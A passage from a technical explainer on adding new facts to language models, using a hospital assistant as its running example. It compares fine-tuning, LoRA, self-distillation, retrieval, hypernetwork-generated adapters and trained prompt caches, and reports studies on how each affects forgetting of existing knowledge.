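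More text helps, but mainly if it is varied. Accuracy with EntiGraph was still rising when the training text reached 350 times the size of the source, whereas Berglund and colleagues' same-order paraphrases produced no reliable reversals. Both successful and failed attempts used LoRA, so using an adapter is not the main obstacle.

How much text the hospital needs therefore depends on what staff will ask. For a telephone directory, about a hundred varied exposures to each number may be enough. Training an assistant to apply a changed protocol to individual patients is much harder. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact to get a model to apply new facts in related tasks, and nobody has yet established the minimum needed.

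## Checking for damage to existing knowledge and limiting it

A model that has learned Heron Ward's extension may no longer name the right drug for an opioid overdose. Tests of the new facts won't reveal this, so the hospital also has to test the model on questions it could answer before training, and collect those questions before training starts.

### The same questions before and after

The hospital can put several hundred questions to the original model, keep the ones it answers correctly, and ask them again after training in exactly the same words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, call the share that turn wrong the flip rate:

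flip rate = (facts right before training and wrong after) / (facts right before training)

Evaluators use only questions with one clear answer, because otherwise a different reply after training could also be correct. If the original model answers 400 questions correctly and the trained model gets 20 of those wrong, the flip rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

If the program samples its answers, some of the original model's correct answers will be lucky guesses that fail on a second attempt. Asking the original model the same questions twice shows how many answers change from correct to wrong without any training. Always choosing the most probable token avoids this problem.

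The choice of questions matters because training damages some kinds of old knowledge far more than others. The hospital's test might include these:

| Kind of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine | Which drug reverses an opioid overdose? | Naloxone |
| Same kind of fact as the new ones | Which number do you dial for an ambulance in the UK? | 999 |
| Similar name | Which country is Heron Island in? | Australia |
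| Half-known fact | Any question that the original model got right under only some prompts | As before |
| No known answer | What is the extension for Osprey Ward? (There is no such ward.) | "I don't know" |

### Facts gained and lost with a rank-1 adapter

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and sorted them with a version of SliCK. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct consistently answered 2,732 of the questions correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly, so the facts in the latter group were classed as unknown. They then trained rank-1 LoRA adapters, with about 1.8 million weights in the feed-forward layers, on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts. After ten training passes, they asked all the questions again under ten different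 prompts.

They also used two multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects.

| New facts in training | New facts learned | Unknown facts that became firmly known | Firmly known facts that became unknown | Questions refused | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 3,189 | 38.2% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 4 | 5 | 758 | 35.9% | 68.2% |
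| 10 | 100% | 111 | 409 | 0 | 30.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 241 | 392 | 0 | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| 100 | 98% | 185 | 314 | 1 | 30.4% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 29.0% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 | 98% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 29.4% | 57.9% |

The adapters learned nearly all the new facts, but training on ten facts made the model lose 15% of the facts it had firmly known. Training on a hundred did slightly less damage. The ten examples fit in a single batch of 16, so each pass over them was one update, and ten updates at a fairly high learning rate (0.001) were enough to cause the 15% loss.

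Part of the damage came from the model repeating certain answers to questions where they didn't belong. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers. The original model's most common answer was "Animalia", the animal kingdom, which it gave 661 times. Such repeated answers accounted for 29% of the firmly known facts lost after training on ten facts, but only 5% after training on a hundred. The hospital can easily check for this problem by counting the most common answers before and after training.

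The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on ten facts, it never declined. Some of the gains came from answering these questions. For example, the original model refused to name the home arena of the Anaheim Storm, a lacrosse team, but a trained one correctly answered "Anaheim Arena". However, the trained model also guesses when it lacks the information, and a hospital would much rather get a refusal than an invented extension for Osprey Ward.

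Pletenev and colleagues tried to limit the damage by adding one or ten paraphrases of each new fact, or one or ten facts that the model already knew. These are the results for 3,000 new facts:

| Added for each new fact | New facts learned | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 29.4% | 57.9% |
| 1 paraphrase | 97% | 31.9% | 60.5% |
| 10 paraphrases | 99% | 30.5% | 44.1% |
| 1 known fact | 92% | 25.7% | 62.3% |
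| 10 known facts | 48% | 26.3% | 55.4% |

They concluded that adding known facts was the best strategy because it best balanced facts gained and lost, but the evidence is mixed. At 500 new facts, the model trained with one known fact per new fact lost 802 firmly known facts, while the model trained with ten lost 1,134. At 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts per new one reduced the losses, but that model had learned less than half of the new material. Adding ten also makes the training set eleven times as large. The number of passes and the learning rate stayed the same, so the extra updates from the larger training set may explain the low MMLU scores.

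An adapter therefore doesn't prevent damage to old knowledge. The study didn't test full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether that would have done more damage.

### Similar facts and similar wording

Real facts make it hard to tell which old knowledge is damaged most, because nobody controls what the model learned beforehand. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* avoids this problem by using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through reworded biographies. They then fine-tuned all its weights on questions about half of those 2,000 and used the other half to test how much it had retained.

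In the main experiment, the researchers replaced one kind of fact in the fine-tuning questions with facts about the 1,000 people the model had never encountered. When only the birth years were new, accuracy on birth years in the test fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Replacing each of the other three kinds of fact caused a similar drop in accuracy on that kind. Accuracy on the unchanged kinds of fact fell by an average of only 1.5 points, and accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell by 3.5 points.

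Accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of new facts rose, as long as the training set still contained some known facts of the same kind. When the researchers removed those known facts, even a small number of new ones did severe damage. The hospital's model knows many standard drug doses, so these results suggest that a training set for local doses should also include standard ones that the model already gets right, which takes little extra work. Telephone extensions carry less risk because the model knew none to begin with.

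The damage depended more on the questions' wording than on their meaning. The researchers trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year was an odd number, and tested variants of those questions.

| Test question compared with the trained one | Shared tokens | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
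| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

The hospital should therefore ask some of its questions about old facts in the wording it used for training. A test that uses only different wording will probably underestimate the damage.

The researchers' explanation is that a model learning about unfamiliar people attends less to the name in the question and more to the words around it. When they penalised changes to the output of the attention layers, the model lost less accuracy on the affected kind of fact and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to the names in the Wikidata questions fell further with the penalty than without it, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

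They also tried saving some known facts for the last 20% of the training data. Accuracy on old facts then came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in throughout worked less well. But they don't report whether the model kept the new facts, and their standard three passes were probably too few for it to learn most of them. The hospital would have to test accuracy on both old and new facts before relying on this method.

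In a further experiment with continued pretraining, the number of updates made a large difference. With a batch size of 16, training on unknown birth years instead of known facts lowered accuracy on known birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. With a batch size of 1, which means many more updates on the same data, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. Small batches help LoRA learn, as Thinking Machines found, but the smallest ones may damage the model's existing knowledge.

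### Facts connected to the new one

Zhang and colleagues looked for damage among facts linked by a shared person, place or thing. They assembled 432,562 facts from Wikidata and taught four models with 2 to 31 billion weights one false fact at a time, such as "the capital of France is Lyon". Each training set had 150 questions about the false fact and 500 about other things. They then tested facts up to five links away from the false one.

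Across about 139,000 tests, models gave wrong answers on 36% of the facts they had previously known. The rate ranged from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. It was higher for facts whose answer is also correct for many other questions, such as "United States", than for facts with rare answers.

It is unclear how much of this damage spread through the links between facts. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 94% for facts one link away and still 75% for facts five links away. Such a small drop suggests broad damage to the model. The researchers planned to check for that with 50 unrelated questions, but the paper gives no scores for them.

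Unlike most of the hospital's updates, these also contradict facts the model has stored. Changed protocols are the most similar, so the hospital should take particular care to test the facts around each protocol change, such as doses of related drugs.

### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on why accuracy on old facts drops. Training Qwen 2.5-1.5B on new facts lowered its accuracy on old ones by about 15 points, while training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

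To find the cause, they made up places and taught the model which country each one is in. Some places had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places had random codes as names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were otherwise the same, and the model learned every new fact in both conditions.

With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random codes, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the name in the question, not on the answer.

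The researchers then made partly realistic names by replacing one or two pieces with code. Before training, they compared the model's internal representation of each kind of name with its representations of real cities, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
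| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises steadily with similarity, and the similarity was there before any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that overlap between new and old names causes much of the forgetting. The hospital can't easily avoid that overlap, though. Staff will ask for Heron Ward by name, so training the model on a code for the ward would be of little use.

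### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single matrix that links names to answers. Each name has a key, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer has a direction, another list of numbers. The matrix *W* is the sum of one product for every stored fact:

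*W* = Σ (answer direction)(key)ᵀ

To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies *W* by Milan's key, **m**, and picks the answer whose direction best matches the result. Before training, "Italy" matches better than "Greece".

Now let **b** be Bergadena's key and **a** the direction for "Greece". One training step on the new fact adds

Δ*W* = η(**a** − **ā**)**b**ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and **ā** is the average of all answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. This also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan:

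change in score = η × **a** · (**a** − **ā**) × (**b** · **m**)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose the other factors multiply to 0.1. If the overlap is 0.7, the step raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 0.07. If a random code replaces Bergadena and the overlap is 0.05, the score rises by only 0.005. The single training step worked through earlier showed the same effect.

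Thousands of new places in different countries push Milan's scores in different directions. Many of the pushes cancel out, but the random variation that remains keeps growing. Under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of forgetting an old fact is roughly

P(forget) ≈ *h*( *c* / (η√(*S*/*d*)) )

Here *c* is how far the right answer leads its nearest rival, *d* is the number of entries in a key, and *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The function *h* falls as the value inside the brackets rises. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the right answer started with a larger lead. The last point would explain why half-known facts were forgotten more than firmly known ones.

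The formula helps identify which facts are most at risk, but it can't be used to calculate losses. Putting the table's overlaps directly into it gives an *S* of about 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names and about 200,000 for a million codes. The codes should then have done more damage, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the names. Some of the measured similarity is probably common to any two inputs and harmless. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict orderings.

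Similarity in spelling is not a good substitute for key overlap, because two cities can have similar keys even if their names share no letters. Zhang and colleagues compared the spelling of the updated name with the names in the facts they tested, and found almost no correlation between similarity and flips. Nearly identical names had a flip rate of 64%, compared with about 35% for dissimilar ones, but they made up less than 1% of the pairs.

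### Limited capacity and the habit of answering

The model probably didn't lose old facts because it ran out of room for new ones. If it had, a million codes should have done about as much damage as a million names. The model was also far from full. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million choices take 7.6 million bits. At an estimated 2 bits per weight, a model of this size can store about 3 billion bits. Capacity could still matter for a small adapter or a much larger set of facts.

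Another explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer every question, even when it doesn't know the answer. This explanation also predicts equal damage from names and codes, because both sets of training questions reward answers the model had no basis for. The experiment is therefore evidence against this being the main reason models lose old facts.

But the model's habit of answering when it doesn't know is a separate problem. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had known, so their measure couldn't detect new guesses about things it had never known. Pletenev and colleagues saw this kind of damage when their model stopped refusing to answer. A remedy that protects known facts, such as those about Milan, may not stop the model from guessing about Osprey Ward, so the hospital's test needs questions with no known answer.

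### Freezing part of the model

Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of protecting old facts, using 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts each time.

| Method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Pulling all weights towards zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
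| Pulling all weights towards an earlier copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Protecting the weights most important to known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | About 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. It still learned the question-and-answer format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in its training set. This makes the method suitable for teaching a model a style or a task, but not a list of extensions.

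Attention-only training may not be a dependable safeguard even for style. The paper says that in models of 7 and 8 billion weights, training all the attention matrices didn't prevent forgetting, and only training a single one did. Zhang and colleagues put their adapters only on attention matrices, and the adapters did a great deal of damage. How much new material a model learns seems to matter more than which layers are trained. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 9% of the new facts in one case, and accuracy on old facts fell to 92%. In another case it learned 24%, and accuracy fell to 88%.

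LoRA protected old facts only a little better than full fine-tuning. The researchers tested only two adapters, of different ranks. Both learned about 95% of the new facts, so their small advantage didn't come from learning less. They were trained with the learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning. Adapters normally use higher rates, which tend to increase forgetting, so a typical adapter might protect old facts less well than these two. LoRA's much clearer advantage after training on code doesn't seem to extend to facts like these.

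The methods that pull weights towards fixed values all limit how far the weights move, but they don't account for which old facts the movement affects. When the researchers protected important weights more strongly, accuracy on old facts rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation limits changes to the model's output instead of its weights. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format of the answers. They saved a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher, and then continued training on known and new facts together with a combined loss:

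total loss = ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × average over tokens of Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

For each possible next token, *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the probability from the model being trained. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and a value below 1 gives more weight to the likely tokens. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

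The two parts of the loss have opposite effects on a new fact. Suppose the teacher gives "Greece" a probability of 2% for Bergadena. The ordinary loss pushes this towards 100%, and the distillation loss pulls it back towards 2%. With λ and τ both at 1, the total loss is smallest halfway between the two, at (1 + 0.02)/2, or 51%. The other countries share the remaining 49% in the same proportions as before. "Greece" is now the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact in the usual sense, but training stops raising its probability at 51% instead of continuing towards 100%. This is probably one reason why Milan is affected less.

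At this halfway point, a program that always takes the most probable token will give the right answer, but one that samples may not. If each correct digit of a four-digit extension has a probability of a little over one half, sampling produces the whole number only about one time in ten. With this method, the hospital should set its assistant to take the most probable token and test it with that setting.

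Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. It also worked in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where accuracy on old facts ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary training. The benefit was largest for half-known facts. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these ended at 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it.

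Using a copy saved before any training as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst accuracy on old ones, perhaps because it made the answer format harder to learn. After the first pass, later copies protected old facts less because they had already lost some of them. A larger λ protects old facts more but slows the learning of new ones.

The researchers also found that the penalty needs to cover only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, out of about 150,000. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The likely tokens include the rival countries, and keeping their relative probabilities steady apparently prevents the damage.

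For the hospital's model of 8 billion weights, a separate teacher would take about 16 GB of memory, and running it would add roughly a third to the computation for full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the teacher could use the same frozen base model, so the only extra memory needed for its weights would be for a saved copy of the adapter. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this combination, but nothing in the method rules it out, and it would be the first thing to try on a single small GPU.

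### A few anchor questions

Zhang and colleagues apply a similar penalty to a separate set of old questions, which they call anchors. The training program penalises any difference between the model's output on these questions and the original model's. Using Qwen3.5-9B, they tested different ways of choosing 100 anchors.

| Anchors | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| Random facts | 74.7% |
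| Facts with rare answers | 71.6% |
| Facts with popular answers | 68.0% |

Popular answers made the best anchors, and as few as five helped, but two-thirds of the connected facts still turned wrong. Results on public sets of false facts varied widely. On one set, popular anchors lowered Qwen's flip rate from 89.7% to 41.4%. For Gemma on the same set, they lowered it from 9.3% to 6.2%, while random anchors raised it to 35.1%. This variation makes it hard to predict what anchors would do for a hospital, but they are easy to add, and naloxone is an obvious candidate.

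### Ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data doesn't consist of neat facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and replies. They tested the model on 229 facts it had firmly known before this training, and used another model to judge how often Qwen's replies to 200 instructions were better than reference replies.

| Training | Old facts correct at the end | Replies preferred |
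|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The researchers report that ordinary training lost 7.4 points, but they measure from a peak of 86.9% partway through. Compared with the original model, the loss was only 2.6 points. The gap between ordinary training and self-distillation is about 13 questions, and the preference scores vary by a point or two between runs. So the result agrees with the main experiment but is much weaker evidence.

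The main experiments also have the same limits as the 2024 one, since they used small models (here 1.5 to 8 billion weights) and new facts with one short answer each. They don't show that self-distillation works with thousands of varied documents, or that a model trained this way can apply a new protocol to a patient. The method should reduce the damage in those cases too, because the cause is probably the same, but it could also slow the learning of material that already takes a lot of training.

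### Protecting a skill

A model can also lose skills such as arithmetic when it learns new facts, and a hospital assistant may need arithmetic to calculate doses. Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *PALoRA*, propose a way to protect one chosen skill. They split each feed-forward matrix into simple pieces called singular directions, which researchers also use to find intruder dimensions. They then train the model on the skill while allowing only the strength of each direction to change. They treat the 64 directions whose strength changes most as the ones the skill depends on. When they later train a LoRA adapter on new facts, they add a penalty for any change along those directions.

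The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems. After training on 1,000 new facts, it scored 72.3% with ordinary LoRA and 81.1% with PALoRA, and both versions answered about 62% of the new facts correctly. Part of PALoRA's advantage comes from earlier mathematics training, which had raised the score to 83.9% and whose weight changes remain in the final model. The choice of which directions to protect also seems to matter, since protecting 64 random ones gave only 72.6%.

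Bilgin and colleagues don't report accuracy on old facts, so their results don't show whether PALoRA would protect the answer about Milan. In their tests, raising the adapter rank from 8 to 64 increased the share of new facts learned from 60.5% to 70.5%, but lowered the mathematics score from 81.0% to 69.4%. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the higher rank preserved slightly more old facts. A rank that helps preserve old facts may therefore still weaken skills, so the hospital should test both.

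### Deciding whether to use the trained model

The hospital can save the model after each training pass and run both tests, one for new facts and one for old, on every saved version. It should decide beforehand how much old knowledge it will accept losing, and weigh errors by how serious they are. Forgetting which country Heron Island is in hardly matters, but a single wrong antidote could be reason enough to reject a version.

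It also helps to train another model on known facts alone, in the same format and for the same number of updates. If that model fails the old-fact test too, the new facts aren't the main problem, and the hospital should first check the learning rate and the number of updates. If only the model trained with new facts fails, the hospital can next try adding more known facts of the same kind and using self-distillation. Self-distillation requires training software that accepts a custom loss, which not every commercial service offers.

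## Training the facts in or supplying them with the question

A trained model can pass both of the hospital's tests and still be the wrong choice, because the hospital could instead leave the model unchanged and put the relevant page in the prompt. The useful comparison is therefore between these two options.

### An early comparison

For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, researchers at Microsoft tested three models of 7 billion weights on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 drafted the questions from Wikipedia passages, and the researchers checked them. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained each model to predict the next word of the passages, either alone or with ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, a search program put up to five of the same passages in the prompt.

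| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no text | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the passages | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained on passages and paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval, no training | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval, trained with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval was much more accurate than training, and training the model first made retrieval worse. But the design favoured retrieval, because each question came from one passage in the store and the right passage was easy to find. The training text was also limited by later standards, and accuracy was still rising with the number of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues' Active Reading, which used far more varied text, was as accurate on obscure Wikipedia questions as putting the document in the prompt, though it was still less accurate on questions about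 company filings.

The Microsoft researchers also tested five exam subjects that were probably covered in the models' pretraining data. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, usually by a few points. The retrieval scores use whichever number of passages worked best for each model and test. With Mistral, accuracy on anatomy ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on the number of passages, and no number was best in every case. A hospital has to choose the number in advance, so it should expect slightly lower accuracy.

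### Long articles and stories

Back and colleagues made a more recent comparison with two sets of long documents. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about articles, and NarrativeQA has open questions about stories. The researchers used 40 NarrativeQA stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens each and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers.

| What the model had | Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | Qwen3-8B, QuALITY | Qwen3-8B, NarrativeQA |
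|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0 | 13.1 | 26.1 | 16.4 |
| One LoRA adapter | 42.4 | 27.1 | 44.1 | 25.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 63.8 | 29.2 | 64.5 | 31.2 |
| Full text | 70.2 | 33.8 | 72.9 | 35.2 |
| One adapter and full text | 64.1 | 35.4 | 67.5 | 32.3 |
| Three merged adapters and full text | 69.2 | 38.8 | 76.3 | 37.2 |

On QuALITY, Llama's adapter closed only about a quarter of the gap between answering without the text and answering with the full text. On NarrativeQA it closed two-thirds. Some of that larger gain may come from style, because an adapter that has learned to give short answers will produce more overlap with short reference answers. That style doesn't help on QuALITY, where the questions are multiple choice.

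Better training text would probably narrow the gap. A similar Llama model trained on EntiGraph's much larger synthetic text scored 56.2% on a larger set of QuALITY questions, which is still below the score for retrieval here.

The paper says that adding external text consistently improves an adapter's performance and that the combination beats either part alone. The table supports the first claim better than the second. One adapter plus the full text scored lower than the full text alone on QuALITY for both models, and on NarrativeQA for Qwen. The paper's QuALITY scores for one adapter with retrieval match the adapter's scores without any text to two decimal places for all four models tested. This is probably a copying error, so the figures shouldn't be relied on.

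Supplying the full text stops being the best option when documents get very long. On 20 documents of more than 100,000 tokens, the small Qwen3-1.7B scored 14.3 with the full text, 17.9 with an adapter and 30.5 with retrieval.

### Splitting the facts among many adapters

The hospital could train a separate adapter on each protocol and switch on the right one for each question. This works well only when the system chooses reliably.

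The same problem appeared with long documents. Back and colleagues cut each article into pieces of 768 tokens, trained a rank-4 adapter on each piece, and used a search program to pick one. Llama scored 37.8% on QuALITY this way, compared with 42.4% when it used a single adapter trained on the whole article. Three other ways of choosing an adapter, based on how the model processed the question's tokens, scored 34–36%.

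Merging several likely adapters gives some protection against a wrong choice, but the arithmetic of merging causes its own problems. Suppose the search picks three adapters, with changes *B*₁*A*₁, *B*₂*A*₂ and *B*₃*A*₃. Stacking them applies all three changes at full strength. In the experiments this pushed the model so far from its original weights that performance collapsed. Averaging the thin matrices separately gives

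(*B*₁ + *B*₂ + *B*₃)(*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃) / 9

Multiplied out, this contains each document's own change at a ninth of its strength, plus six products that pair one document's *B* with another's *A*. The TIES method did slightly better. It discards the smallest changes, determines whether the adapters mostly raise or lower each remaining number, and averages only the changes in that direction. With TIES, three merged adapters scored 42.4% on QuALITY, level with the single adapter. On NarrativeQA they scored 22.4, compared with 27.1 for the single adapter, probably because questions about a story often need facts from several pieces.

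Back and colleagues measured the harm from merging alone by removing the search and merging only adapters for documents that the test questions came from. Scores were highest with one adapter and fell steadily as the number rose to five. A question about moving a stroke patient between two wards might need three protocols, and merging their adapters would make the answer worse in the same way.

### Networks that write an adapter

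Training an adapter for each document takes minutes, but a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) can generate one in under a second.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The frozen model reads the document, producing lists of numbers at every layer. The hypernetwork takes those lists as input and outputs a pair of rank-8 LoRA matrices for each layer. With this adapter attached, the model answers questions about the document without needing its text. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks and stacks their adapters, so four chunks give rank 32.

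The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 3.2 million documents, most with ten generated questions. For each question, they compared two versions of the model, one with the document in its prompt and one with only the generated adapter. They adjusted the hypernetwork to bring the two versions' output probabilities closer together, using the same measure as self-distillation. Once trained on enough documents, the hypernetwork can generate adapters for new ones without further training.

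On three reading tests with short passages, the model with an adapter generated by the hypernetwork scored about 82%, 66% and 91% of what it scored with the passage in its prompt. On three tests with longer documents, the figures were 86%, 48% and 53%. In a smaller comparison, the hypernetwork took a tenth of a second and reached 87%, while training an adapter on 100 generated questions took over ten minutes and reached 65%. The researchers expect an adapter trained on hundreds or thousands of questions to score higher than the hypernetwork's.

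Generated adapters can also damage existing knowledge. When the researchers gave the hypernetwork only a sentence telling the model it was a useful assistant, the model's score on unrelated questions fell from 0.201 to 0.096. An adapter trained on that sentence in the ordinary way caused no such drop. The hypernetwork was trained only with questions about the document it had just been given, so it may have learned to generate adapters that make the model treat every question as being about that document.

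Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 processors, or 960 processor-hours. Even at the $8 an hour quoted earlier for the older H100, that would cost about $7,700. Each new base model also needs a new hypernetwork. No hospital would do this for one set of protocols, but a company could spread the cost over many customers.

In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) reduced the retraining problem by training most of the hypernetwork on small models and then fitting it to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Fitting still took about three days on 64 H200s and cost roughly $37,000 at the same rate. With documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens correctly, against 63.4% without an adapter. This test supplied the correct text up to each token, so it measured how well the model could continue a document, not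 whether it could answer questions. At 8,192 tokens the adapter gave almost no benefit, and at 16,384 it made predictions far worse.

Later training could also make such a network worse at answering questions without the document. *Microfitting* (2026) describes further training of the Internalizer in which four of every five questions came with the document. Accuracy rose with the document but fell without it.

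Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, measured how hypernetworks improve with size. They used questions built from Wikidata and fitted the results to

loss = *a* · *T*ᵇ

where *T* is the number of weights in the model that receives the adapter. On reworded questions about subjects left out of training, *b* was −0.107 for the hypernetwork, −0.083 for LoRA and −0.069 for full fine-tuning. Doubling the model's size would therefore cut the loss by about 7%, 6% and 5% respectively. On subjects included in training, LoRA and full fine-tuning improved slightly faster than the hypernetwork. These are rates of improvement, so they don't show which method answers more questions correctly at a given size.

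It is also unclear what the comparison measured. The paper says that no method could consult the collection of facts during testing, but elsewhere it says the hypernetwork worked from facts supplied with each question. The tested facts were absent from the training set, so a fine-tuned model could not have learned them there. If the hypernetwork received the relevant fact, it was doing something closer to retrieval. Size is also a practical problem, because the largest hypernetwork had about 2.5 billion weights, more than the 1.5 billion in the model it was used with.

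### Trained prompt caches and a separate channel for text

When a transformer reads a prompt, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The model uses this key-value cache when it processes later tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so the hospital's 500,000 tokens of documents would need 66 GB, more than the model's own weights. The documents are also too long for the model's context window.

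*Cartridges* (2025) describes replacing this cache with a much smaller trained one. The model generates questions about pieces of the documents and answers them, and training adjusts the small cache until the model answers as it would with the text in its prompt. The model's weights stay frozen. The method resembles the trained prefixes described earlier but uses many more numbers. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports compression of 10 to 100 times, which would shrink the hospital's cache to between 0.7 and 7 GB.

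In the *Cartridges* experiments, a trained cache did better than a LoRA adapter on questions about the documents and on other tasks. Users could also join separately trained caches and ask questions across them, which merged adapters handle badly. Tan and colleagues found that trained prompts stored far less per parameter than LoRA, but a cache can make up for that by having more parameters. A 5,000-position cache for Llama 3.1 8B has about 330 million trained parameters, twice as many as a rank-64 adapter.

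A trained cache still has to be trained again when the documents change. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, avoided this by keeping the facts as text and changing how the model reads them. They were trying to solve a problem with retrieval: a model may ignore a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. Their explanation is that the passage competes for attention with the rest of the prompt:

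share of attention on the passage = *S*ₚ / (*S*ₚ + *S*ᵣ)

*S*ₚ is the total strength of the matches with the passage, and *S*ᵣ is the total for everything else. If *S*ₚ is 2 and *S*ᵣ is 8, the passage gets 20% of the attention. TokenMem processes the passage through separate attention, where it always gets 100%. A small trained gate with 3 to 7 million weights then sets how much of the result enters the model. Adding or removing a fact means editing the store.

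| Qwen3-8B | No text | Retrieval | TokenMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, correct passage | 49.1% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Medical questions, correct passage | 71.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Medical questions, answer follows a false passage | 10.4% | 47.4% | 61.5% |

TokenMem followed contradictory passages more often than retrieval did in nine of ten comparisons across five models, but it was less accurate than retrieval when the passages were correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 54.7% on the medical questions, below the 68.8% the model scored with no passage.

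The comparison doesn't show that the separate channel caused the difference. Yu and colleagues trained the gate on false passages to follow them, and without that training TokenMem almost always ignored science passages that were contradictory. The retrieval model had no equivalent training, and its passages were compressed to 64 tokens, while TokenMem's could be up to 256 tokens long.

### When training pays for itself

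An adapter saves the cost of reading the text again for every question. If it costs nothing extra to run, it pays for itself after

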